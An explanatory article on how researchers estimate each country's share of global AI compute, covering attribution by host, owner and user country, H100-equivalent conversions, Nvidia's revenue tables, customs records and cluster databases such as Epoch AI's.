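# How National Shares of Global AI Compute Are Estimated

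## What a national share of AI compute measures

AI compute is the processing power that trains AI models and runs them for their users. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, processors that companies such as Nvidia and Google design mainly for this work. A country's share of global AI compute is its own quantity of that power divided by the world's:

share = (the country's compute) ÷ (the world's compute)

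Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they have or where they keep them, so researchers have to estimate both a country's compute and the world total. Many published figures trace back to Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI models, chips and data centers. In October 2026, Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself.

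Many people want this number, for different reasons. The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the officials who enforce those controls need to know where chips are. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* describes growing interest among US policymakers in technical methods for verifying a chip's location. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the administration's economic policy by citing a US share of about 60% in 2025 and 80% by 2028, in remarks reported in IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026). Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted AI clusters with Epoch's data and treated the Chinese values as lower bounds. In think-tank work, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* sketches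 how Europe might triple its share of roughly 5%. People who propose halting frontier AI development, in one country or several, also need the figure for a first idea of how much of the world's capacity a halt would reach.

Bessent's 60% and Epoch's 72% do not obviously agree. Neither matches the 46% that a Chinese academician gave for the United States in September 2026, alongside 21% for China (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). All three could be arithmetically correct, because estimates differ in which machines they count, whom they attribute the machines to, and what date and unit they use.

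### Chips, speed and clusters

The usual measure of a chip is its speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations it can perform per second. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compares countries by adding up the peak speeds of the machines on the Top500, a public list of supercomputers, and finds that four countries had 74% of the listed capacity as of 2023. The Top500 is a poor guide to AI compute, though, because entry is voluntary, many of the largest AI companies don't submit their machines, and the list mixes machines for scientific simulation with machines for AI.

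Counting AI compute starts with a rule for which chips to include. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) began with an existing catalog of machine-learning hardware. They counted a chip from outside the catalog only if it supported the short number formats common in AI training, had dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices and very fast memory, and had already been used to train at least one notable model.

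A chip's speed also depends on whether it stores each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, because it can process shorter numbers faster. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts usually compare others to, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones, so a speed given without its number format can be off by a factor of two.

Companies network AI chips into clusters so that thousands of them can work on one task. Some estimates count clusters and others count chips, and counting clusters can lower a country's share. Pilz and colleagues included a system only if it stood on one continuous campus and, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, built by the AI company xAI with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed roughly 2,000 chips of the same kind to be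 included. A country that kept its chips in hundreds of small server rooms would have been missing from the count, even though its chips are part of the world's stock.

### Host, owner and user country

Suppose an American company owns a cluster of 10,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese company, which uses it remotely to train models. Which country's share of AI compute should include the cluster?

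Suppose AI chips are located in Malaysia, owned by a company headquartered in the United States, and used by an organization based in China. Malaysia is the host country, the United States is the owner country, and China is the user country. The chips can correctly be assigned to any of the three, so an analyst has to choose between host, owner, and user country before adding up national totals.

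A hypothetical world of 100,000 H100s, including the hypothetical cluster, shows the effect on shares. Outside the cluster, American companies own and use 70,000 at home, Chinese companies own and use 15,000 at home, and the remaining 5,000 are in other countries that own and use what they host.

| Rule | United States | China | Malaysia | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host country | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
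| Owner country | 80% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| User country | 70% | 25% | 0% | 5% |

No chip has moved between the rows. Yet China's share is 15% or 25%, and Malaysia is either a significant AI power or absent altogether.

Which row to read depends on the question. The host government can inspect the building, cut its electricity or seize what is inside, so the host row suits questions about law enforcement and power grids. The owner, whose government can put pressure on it, decides who gets the chips when the current lease ends. The user row comes closest to showing which country's developers can train large models this year. "User" means the organization running the work, so when an American company uses rented chips to answer questions from people in India, the compute counts as American.

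Renting compute is normal among the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its median estimate of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or the computing power of that many H100 chips. That was slightly more than its estimate for Google DeepMind, though both estimates are highly uncertain. OpenAI owned very little of this compute, and Anthropic also rents most of what it uses.

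The chain of leases can be long. Epoch AI's table of clusters records a plan for a site in Abilene, Texas, under which Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. The table lists Oracle as the owner, although Oracle would be a tenant. This hardly matters for a national share, since the site and all three companies are American. If one link in the chain were abroad, the three rules would no longer assign the cluster to the same country.

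Epoch assigns ownership informally, without a legal or financial test, and notes that outside investors or a data center developer may own part of what it credits to a technology company. Its "China" category means companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese state. By default, the category covers chips bought through official channels, and readers have to turn on Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips separately.

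Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is close to the 72% that ended up in the United States, but the two figures follow different counting rules, so they don't confirm each other. The 71% includes the five companies' data centers abroad and excludes all other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, so the complete American share by owner must be higher. The 72% includes all chips in the United States, whoever owns them, and excludes American companies' data centers abroad.

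Sellers' accounts add another location, the billing address. Nvidia has long used billing addresses to report revenue by region, but these may differ from the location of the host, the owner or the user.

### Stock and sales

An estimate of a share must also specify a date and whether it measures stock or sales. The compute stock is all the AI chips usable on a given day. Sales are the chips that chipmakers delivered over a quarter or a year. In principle, the stock equals all past deliveries minus the chips that have broken, gone out of service, or not yet been installed.

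A country's share of installed AI computing power can differ from its share of new computing power because the total is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of the computing power in place at the end of a year was added during that year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after faster growth in 2023.

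A country can buy many chips and still see its share of world compute fall. For example, a hypothetical country with 10% of a world stock of one million H100s has 100,000. If the world adds 2.3 million over the next year and the country gets 2% of those, or 46,000, its stock grows by nearly half but its share drops from 10% to 4.4%.

The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), citing Epoch's October release, reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, against 72% for the whole period since 2022. Quoting 78% as the American share of the world's AI compute would confuse a flow with a stock. If the United States kept taking 78% of new compute, its cumulative share would rise quickly toward that figure.

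Counts based on deliveries also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch's counts of chips by owner rest mostly on the revenue that chip sellers book when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. The finished servers must then reach a data center, and installation can take further weeks or months. With the stock growing 3.3-fold a year, a three-month gap between delivery and operation would leave about a quarter of all delivered computing power not yet running. If every country installed chips at the same speed, this gap would not change national shares. But a country short of electricity or finished buildings would have a smaller share of working compute than its deliveries suggest.

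Export licenses are an even poorer measure of compute. In November 2026, a US House committee released records of approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. The entries were marked "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so counting those chips in China's stock would be an error.

Counting planned data centers can cause the same error on a larger scale. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking from the data center company TRG Datacenters, puts the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents. That is more than six times Epoch's estimate of what the five leading AI developers together were using in December 2025. The ranking draws on Epoch's cluster table, which includes unbuilt sites. Three planned American entries alone total about 30 million H100-equivalents: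 a Meta campus in Louisiana, a later phase of the Abilene site, and a second Meta campus that was only rumored. The rumored campus makes up 20 million of that total, and Epoch had marked it "Unlikely." TRG appears to have counted planned hardware along with existing hardware, which would inflate the shares of whichever countries announce the biggest projects.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them one by one misleads. The common remedy is to express every chip as a number of H100s. For each type of chip, multiply the number of units by that chip's peak speed, divide by the peak speed of the H100, and then add up the types:

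H100-equivalents = Σᵢ nᵢ × (pᵢ ÷ p_H100)

Here nᵢ is the number of chips of type i, pᵢ is the peak speed of one such chip, and p_H100 is the peak speed of one H100. Epoch's example is Google's TPUv7, which can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A country with one million TPUv7s and half a million H100s would have 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

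The formula uses "dense" speeds, which exclude the higher speeds that chipmakers often advertise but that a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the calculation. Epoch compares chips at 8-bit precision and uses the 16-bit speed for a chip that cannot handle 8-bit numbers. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would therefore count as about half an H100. That figure is too low for work in 16-bit numbers but about right for a company that has moved to 8 bits.

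A country's share of AI compute can change considerably with the unit, even when the chips stay the same. According to 何, Epoch's October figures give China about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, partly because China relies more on slower chips. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5% of global AI compute in gigawatts but around 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese hardware needs more power for the same work. The forecast still uses gigawatts. It mainly compares Europe with the United States, which run the same hardware, and energy planners need figures in gigawatts. That seems a fair choice for those two, but it makes China's share more than twice as high as it is in H100-equivalents.

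Peak speed is also a theoretical maximum taken from a data sheet. Pilz and colleagues caution that it may not reflect how useful chips are for large-scale training. Actual speed depends on software and on how fast the chips exchange data, and the formula includes neither. A hundred thousand H100s on one campus therefore count the same as a hundred thousand scattered across a country, though only those on the campus could easily be used together on one model.

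### The H20 by speed and by bandwidth

Memory is missing from the formula too, and one chip shows how much can hang on that. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers at a time when American export rules capped a chip's arithmetic speed but not the speed of its memory. At 16-bit precision the H20 peaks at 148 trillion FLOP/s, against 989 trillion for the H100. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic, is 4.0 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35. One million H20s are therefore worth

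- by speed: 1,000,000 × 148 ÷ 989 ≈ 150,000 H100s
- by bandwidth: 1,000,000 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1,190,000 H100s

Relative to an H100, an H20 rates about eight times higher on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. If one country had a million H20s and the rest of the world had three million H100s, that country would hold 25% of the chips, just under 5% of the arithmetic speed and 28% of the memory bandwidth.

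For training, a chip's calculation speed is a better guide than its memory speed. A model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, which a chip has to fetch from memory before it can calculate with them. During training, the chip runs thousands of pieces of text through the model together, so it uses each weight it fetches in thousands of calculations. The calculations take far longer than the fetching, so faster memory would help little.

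Inference, or running a trained model, is often limited by how fast the chip can read its memory rather than how fast it can do arithmetic. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights again for each token. Consider a hypothetical model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each, or 60 gigabytes, serving a single user. For each token, the chip must read all 60 gigabytes and perform about 60 billion operations. At peak rates, the H100 takes 18 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, while the H20 takes 15 milliseconds and 0.4 milliseconds. Reading memory takes most of the time on both chips, so the H20 is faster despite its slower arithmetic.

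Companies serve many users at once when they can. One pass through the weights can produce a token for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with each user added. In this example, the two chips are equally fast at about 44 simultaneous users, and by 300 the H100 is nearly seven times as fast, the same ratio as in training. Reading a long prompt also resembles training, since the chip can process all the words together. Long conversations favor the H20 again, because the chip must also fetch a record of each conversation from memory, and users cannot share these records as they share the weights.

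So no single ratio converts H20s to H100s for all inference, and the bandwidth figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. Published shares in H100-equivalents nearly always use computing speed. For a country that owns many H20s, such a share is a reasonable guide to the models it could train but probably understates how many users it could serve.

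## Assigning chip sales to countries

To turn chip sales into national shares, an analyst has to assign every chip to a country. Chipmakers' and customs records can place the same chip in four different countries. Chipmakers know where they send their invoices, and customs officers know what crosses a border, but neither has to find out where the chip ends up running.

### The paper trail of one chip

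Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a server rack that holds 72 AI chips. In March 2026 a subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron asked US customs how to declare such racks. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's reply, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), describes their route. The chips travel from Taiwan to Mexico in 18 trays of four. Workers there mount the trays in a rack, add cooling, power and network equipment, test the rack and ship it to the United States.

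The money can take another route. For example, Nvidia might sell the chips to a server maker headquartered in Taiwan that has its bills sent to an office in Singapore. The server maker might then sell the finished rack through a reseller to an American cloud company.

| Step | Where | Records that arise |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia | Taiwan | None that names a final customer |
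| Nvidia delivers the chips to the server maker | Taiwan | Nvidia's revenue, and an invoice addressed to Singapore |
| The server maker ships the trays to its plant | Taiwan to Mexico | A Taiwanese export record and a Mexican import record |
| The server maker ships the finished rack | Mexico to the United States | A Mexican export record and a US import record |
| The reseller buys the rack and sells it on | United States | Two more sales and invoices, and capital spending in the cloud company's accounts |
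| The cloud company installs the rack | United States | No public record of the chips |

The country assigned to these chips depends on the method. It is Singapore if sales are assigned by invoice, Taiwan if by the headquarters of Nvidia's customer, Mexico if by the last country the chips left, and the United States if by where the chips are located.

Nvidia calls the server maker a direct customer and the cloud company at the end of the supply chain an indirect customer. It has to estimate indirect customers' purchases from order information, product specifications and internal sales data, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

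The seller's address can add to the confusion. Nvidia (2024) stated in a document filed in the German parliament's lobby register that ownership of its products passes to customers directly from its Singapore subsidiary. But Nvidia's accounts sorted sales by the customer's address, so the subsidiary's location doesn't explain why Singapore features so prominently in them.

### Nvidia's revenue by country

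Nvidia publishes a table of revenue by geography in its annual report (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025) assigns sales to countries by the customer's billing location and warns that the end customer and shipping location may be elsewhere. Nvidia used this method through the quarter ending in July 2025, then switched to the location of the customer's headquarters in its next quarterly report. It explained that customers had often centralized their invoices at the billing location, while the products almost always went somewhere else. The new report kept the warning but replaced "billing" with "headquarters."

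Nvidia also recalculated earlier years, so readers can compare the same sales on both bases. The headquarters column comes from *Segment Information* in Nvidia's fiscal 2026 annual report.

| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion (47%) | $77.5 billion (59%) |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion (18%) | no separate line |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion (16%) | $23.6 billion (18%) |
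| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion (13%) | $25.0 billion (19%) |
| Other | $7.9 billion (6%) | $4.4 billion (3%) |
| Total | $130.5 billion | $130.5 billion |

China's share is nearly 50% larger in the right-hand column. Companies headquartered in China must have had at least $7.9 billion of purchases billed outside the country. The gap between the two shares was wider in the quarter ending in April 2025, when China accounted for $5.5 billion (13% of revenue) by billing location and $9.7 billion (22%) by headquarters.

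The headquarters figure better indicates which country's companies are buying. But it doesn't show where the chips are installed, since a Chinese company may install them in Malaysia, and it doesn't show who ends up owning them when the buyer is a server maker.

Taiwan is the clearest example of a country whose share of Nvidia's revenue doesn't reflect its share of new AI chips. Customers headquartered there accounted for $42.3 billion, or 20%, of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, but Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. For the quarter ending in October 2025, its estimate was 86%. Nvidia combines the United States and Europe in these estimates, so they can't be used to calculate a share for either one.

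The American figure has the same flaw, because the table counts purchases by Dell and Supermicro as American even when they sell the servers abroad. Both companies are American server makers and large direct customers of Nvidia. Nvidia gives no estimate of how much they resell to foreign customers.

Smaller countries barely appear in Nvidia's revenue breakdown by country. According to Epoch AI, "sovereign AI" made up 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, which would be about $29 billion. The term is marketing language for computing projects meant to strengthen a country other than the United States, and Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources of demand. The "Other" line, which includes all five countries, came to only $4.3 billion in fiscal 2026. Most of the revenue from these projects must therefore be counted under the United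 States, Taiwan or China, where the server makers that supplied the hardware have their headquarters.

The tables also cover everything Nvidia sells. Fiscal 2025 revenue included $11.4 billion from gaming products and $13.0 billion from networking equipment, and the company doesn't break either down by country.

The US government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter ending that July. But its revenue that quarter from customers with headquarters in China was $4.0 billion, calculated by subtracting the quarters before and after from its nine-month total. That revenue could include gaming cards, networking equipment and servers for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. An analyst who divided it by the price of an AI chip and assigned the result to China would overcount the AI chips there.

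In the quarter ending in April 2026, Nvidia attributed 78% of its revenue to customers headquartered in the United States, 15% to Taiwan and 6% to China. The American share had been 58% a year earlier. Some of the rise may come from a change in who places the orders. In fiscal 2025 Nvidia listed only server makers, distributors and similar firms as examples of direct customers, and from October 2025 the list also included cloud companies. If an American cloud company stops buying through a Taiwanese server maker and orders directly from Nvidia, the American share of revenue rises even if the chips go to the same building.

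Epoch's figure for the first half of 2026 also happens to be 78%, but it measures the computing power of chips from many companies by location, whereas Nvidia's measures only its own revenue by customer headquarters.

### The Singapore invoices

The country where Nvidia bills a customer can differ from the country where it ships the hardware. In fiscal 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore. In a footnote to the same table, Nvidia stated that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue, or less than $2.6 billion. Treating billing locations as destinations would overstate shipments to Singapore at least ninefold and omit more than $21 billion of hardware from other countries' totals.

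Comparing years makes the error worse. By billing location, Singapore's share was 8% in fiscal 2023, 11% in fiscal 2024 and 18% in fiscal 2025, and reached 22% in the quarter ending in July 2025. A chart of those figures would make Singapore appear to overtake nearly every large economy in AI.

When 15% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter came from Singapore, Data Center Dynamics reported that the country had spent $600 per resident on Nvidia chips, compared with $60 in the United States and about $3 in China. The outlet also reported readers' objections that the figure reflected where customers received their bills.

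Singapore's government has given an account that fits Nvidia's. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told lawmakers that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October 2024. Nvidia attributed 22% of its sales to the country in that quarter. Tan said the chips that did arrive went mostly to large enterprises and the government (Fortune, 2025).

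Tan spoke amid suspicions that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. The gap between invoices and deliveries is poor evidence of this, because centralized billing alone can produce such a gap. But the gap doesn't rule out diversion either, because Nvidia disclosed how little it shipped to Singapore but not where the other goods went.

Nvidia reported in August 2025 that more than 99% of the "controlled" data center computing hardware billed to Singapore in the first half of fiscal 2026 was for orders from customers based in the United States. "Controlled" means that the product meets the technical thresholds in certain US export rules, so the figure excludes networking equipment, gaming cards and any AI chips below the thresholds. The figure is also based on where the customers are, so it would include any hardware that American companies sent to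 data centers in Europe or Asia.

How analysts should reassign Nvidia's Singapore revenue depends on whether they are estimating shares by owner country or by host country. Moving most of it to the United States is reasonable for shares by owner. For shares by host, Nvidia's figures show only that nearly all of the hardware should be subtracted from Singapore's total, not which countries it should be added to.

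### Customs records

Customs records show where goods are shipped rather than where they are billed, so they come closer to showing which country hosts the chips. Epoch's 72% estimate for the United States is based on these records. To use them, analysts first have to separate AI chips from other traded goods.

Most international trade statistics sort goods by six-digit product codes that countries share. In the Federal Reserve's staff note on AI trade, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, chose three codes:

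- 8471.50, processing units, such as complete Nvidia servers
- 8471.80, other units of computers, such as the boards that carry AI chips inside a server
- 8473.30, parts and accessories, such as graphics cards

All three codes also include goods unrelated to AI. For example, 8473.30 covers Nvidia's GeForce cards, which many people buy to play video games. Other AI hardware is traded under different codes, so a total based on these three can leave out AI hardware as well as include unrelated goods. The three codes are still a much narrower selection than the World Trade Organization's, which covers about 100 product lines, including raw silicon and chipmaking machines.

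A more specific code doesn't solve the problem. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors, which include Nvidia's AI chips. De Soyres and colleagues found that recorded imports under it were far smaller than expected from TSMC's production for Nvidia. They think the likely reason is that the chips arrive inside servers or on graphics cards, and customs officers record the larger product.

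Exporting and importing countries can also classify the same shipment differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes combined. American officials put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwanese officials recorded more under each of the other two codes. An analyst who used 8471.50 alone would get a different volume of server trade from each country's data. Adding the three codes removes most of this discrepancy but also includes more goods unrelated to AI.

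Re-exports are harder to fix. The Pegatron trays enter Mexico under 8471.50, and the finished rack enters the United States under 8471.50 too. With invented prices of $3.0 million for the trays and $3.6 million for the rack, world imports come to $6.6 million for a rack worth $3.6 million. Mexico appears to have 45% of the purchases, although it keeps none of the chips. The remedy is to count only what stays:

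hardware kept = domestic production + imports − exports

In the example, Mexico imports $3.0 million, adds $0.6 million of value and exports $3.6 million, so it keeps nothing, and the United States keeps the full $3.6 million. With real data the subtraction is less accurate, because the codes are broad, the trays may arrive in one month and leave as racks in another, and either country's records may be wrong.

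Trade through Mexico is now large enough to distort estimates of where chips end up. Taiwan supplied 13.4% of all Mexican imports in the year to June 2026, up from 2.1% in 2019, with servers leading the growth, according to S&P Global (2026). Much of that hardware is assembled in Mexico and then exported to the United States. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026) cites an analysis by the bank Banamex in which Mexico supplied 34.5% of US server imports in the first half of 2026, just behind Taiwan's 36%. Counting only direct shipments from Taiwan would therefore miss more than a third of US server imports, and treating Taiwanese shipments to Mexico as Mexican compute would greatly overstate Mexico's share.

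A product's recorded country of origin doesn't necessarily show the route it took. In the Pegatron case, U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled that the rack's origin was Taiwan for certain additional duties, because assembly in Mexico had not turned the trays into a new and different product. Under the North American trade agreement, the agency treated the same rack as an originating good, so it qualified for the agreement's lower duties.

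Trade totals are in dollars, so even when a total is accurate, the analyst has to work out which chips the money bought before converting it to H100-equivalents. Customs data also miss chips that never cross a border, such as those a Chinese company makes and sells at home, and they may list smuggled chips under the country where the smuggler declared them.

### Counting by owner

Another approach is to identify the companies that own the chips and count each company's chips toward the country where it is headquartered. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset that does this for the largest American cloud companies, the developer xAI and Chinese customers as a group.

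Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips have been sold, mainly from chipmakers' revenue and average prices. It then divides Nvidia's chips among the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers around the world. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that about half of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Epoch assumes that this half includes hardware the customers bought through server makers, since their direct orders alone could hardly account for that much revenue.

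However, the group of companies covered by "about half" has changed. Through July 2025, Nvidia gave the figure for "large cloud service providers," which Epoch takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it reported slightly over half for "hyperscalers," which also include Meta. Epoch calculates from the earlier figure that all five companies together had accounted for about 60%, so their share had fallen.

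Epoch uses outside analysts' estimates to split the total among the five. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent, Alphabet. Data center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Epoch divides these shares by 0.88 to get shares of data center revenue, which gives about 21% for Microsoft and about 11% for Meta. The research firm Omdia estimated the number of Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024, with Microsoft at 485,000 and Meta next at 224,000.

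These estimates mostly date from 2024 and early 2025, so Epoch uses capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) to check whether they still hold. Meta's capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's data center revenue in the nearly matching fiscal year was $194 billion. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of that revenue, it would have spent about $21 billion on Nvidia hardware, or 30% of its capital spending. Epoch calculates that this would have been a slightly smaller fraction than in 2024, which is hard to believe of a company that was building AI data centers as fast as it could. Epoch settled on a share of about 13%, which implies that Meta spent $25 billion on Nvidia hardware, or 35% of its capital spending.

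The check is weaker for Amazon and Google. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses for its retail business, and both companies spend heavily on AI chips of their own design. None of the hyperscalers publishes how much of its capital spending goes to AI chips.

Large buyers also pay less, so their share of the money is lower than their share of the chips. If the hyperscalers account for a fraction h of sales and receive a discount d, then

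share of chips = share of revenue × (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is one half and the discount is 5% to 10%, the correction is 3% to 6%, which raises Microsoft's share from 21% of the revenue to about 22% of the chips. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the revenue shares.

Other owners disclose more. CoreWeave reported having 250,000 AI chips at the end of 2024. For 2025 it published only the electrical capacity of its data centers, from which Epoch estimated 520,000 chips, or about 852,000 H100-equivalents, including some not yet installed. To test this estimate, Epoch calculated the rent that the installed chips should have earned in 2025. The result was $4.9 billion, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion, which makes the estimate one of the firmer ones in the dataset. For xAI, Epoch added up the capacity of the company's two large data centers near Memphis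 and got about 550,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch assigns some chips by rule. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's own chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to China. It also assigns to China the models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but there is at least one exception to this rule, since Nvidia reported selling about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the quarter ending in July 2025. The rule for TPUs will also need revising, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of them for itself. Epoch expects those orders to make up 10% to 20% of TPU production in 2026, though the chips will count as American either way.

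### What ownership shows about countries

When it launched the dataset, Epoch AI estimated that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle controlled about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Its figure for the end of 2025 is 71%. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google was the largest owner, with around 25% of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's came from TPUs. Counting only Google's purchases from Nvidia would therefore greatly understate its compute.

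The 71% leaves out xAI and CoreWeave, which together have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch describes xAI's 550,000 as around 3% of Nvidia's AI chip sales since 2022, which implies total sales of roughly 18 million H100-equivalents. Since Nvidia supplies more than half of the world's AI compute, the world total should be between 18 million and 36 million. xAI and CoreWeave should therefore add 4 to 8 percentage points, bringing the seven companies' share to between 75% and 79%. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that a figure for "American companies" that counts only five of them is several points too low.

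The true American share is higher still, by an unknown amount. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of compute in an "Other" category for which Epoch has no full breakdown. This category holds roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips. It includes American owners such as Tesla, which reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025, along with dozens of smaller cloud companies in many countries. Without a list of those companies and the chips they own, nobody can use this dataset to calculate the share of compute that belongs to French or Canadian owners.

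The dataset also can't show what share of compute is inside any country's borders. Epoch uses each company's worldwide capital spending, which doesn't separate data centers at home from those abroad. Nvidia's estimates of sales to end customers don't help either, because they assign sales by where the customer is based.

The United States' shares by owner country and by host country are similar. American companies own at least about 75% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch estimates from customs data that 72% of recently added compute is in the United States. If both figures are right, American companies keep more compute abroad than foreign companies keep in the United States. But the figures differ in date and method, and a modest error in either could reverse that conclusion.

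## Listing AI clusters one by one

Researchers build a cluster database by collecting public descriptions of individual AI clusters, working out how many chips each one has, and adding up the totals by country. Revenue tables and customs records, by contrast, can be used to trace chips only as far as a company or a border. A complete list of clusters would give every host country's share directly, but no public list is close to complete, so the shares depend on which clusters researchers find.

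### The TOP500

The TOP500 has ranked supercomputers since 1993 on LINPACK, which tests how fast a machine solves linear equations using 64-bit numbers. AI work uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and machines with similar LINPACK scores can differ widely in AI performance. In a comparison by Pilz and colleagues, Microsoft's Eagle scores about 1.3 times as high as Japan's Fugaku on LINPACK but is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit precision, because Fugaku has no chips optimized for short number formats.

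Running LINPACK also uses time that a machine could spend on paid work, so cloud companies have little reason to enter the ranking. Fortune (2026) reports that the top five machines in June 2026 were all at public research centers. The second of them, El Capitan at a US government laboratory, had only 22% of the 16-bit performance of xAI's Colossus in March 2025.

Chinese owners stopped submitting new systems to the TOP500 list in 2022, presumably to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions. Then in June 2026 LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). It has no GPUs or other accelerators, and experts told Reuters in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) that the result might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than China's position in AI. LineShine was still first in November, when TOP500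 (2026) noted that nobody had reported another big Chinese system.

Counting TOP500 entries by country puts China fourth, behind Japan and Germany, even though those two countries have only a marginal share of AI compute. The June list had 162 systems in the United States, 44 in Japan, 41 in Germany and 30 in China, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026*.

### Finding clusters and counting their chips

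Pilz and colleagues built their dataset because no comparable public list existed for AI. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" over successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and also searched country by country. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the names and chip counts of any clusters mentioned in more than 20,000 web pages. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They added systems from the TOP500, an AI benchmark called MLPerf, a marketplace for renting chips and Epoch's records of notable AI models. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

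When an owner publishes the number and type of chips in a cluster, researchers multiply the number by the performance of each chip to estimate the cluster's compute. Otherwise they have to infer the number of chips. For a TOP500 machine, they can divide the number of accelerator cores by the cores in each chip. Germany's Jupiter, for example, has 3,106,752 accelerator cores and 132 cores per chip, which makes 23,536 chips.

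Companies' announcements are often vague. Oracle advertised a cluster that "scales up to" 65,536 Nvidia H200s, which could mean that the cluster exists or that Oracle is willing to build one that large. Epoch AI thought Oracle had very likely built it, so it listed the cluster as existing and noted the doubt. The cluster's 66,000 H100-equivalents are equal to nearly 8% of all the American compute that Pilz and colleagues recorded.

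A Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, was even harder to estimate, because almost everything known about it came from inference and rumor. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 32,000 H100s per building. Satellite images showed five finished buildings, but not whether they contained chips. Other evidence suggested about 75,000 chips in mid-2024. Epoch entered 100,000, which is nearly the total for all the Chinese systems in the 2025 analysis, measured in H100-equivalents.

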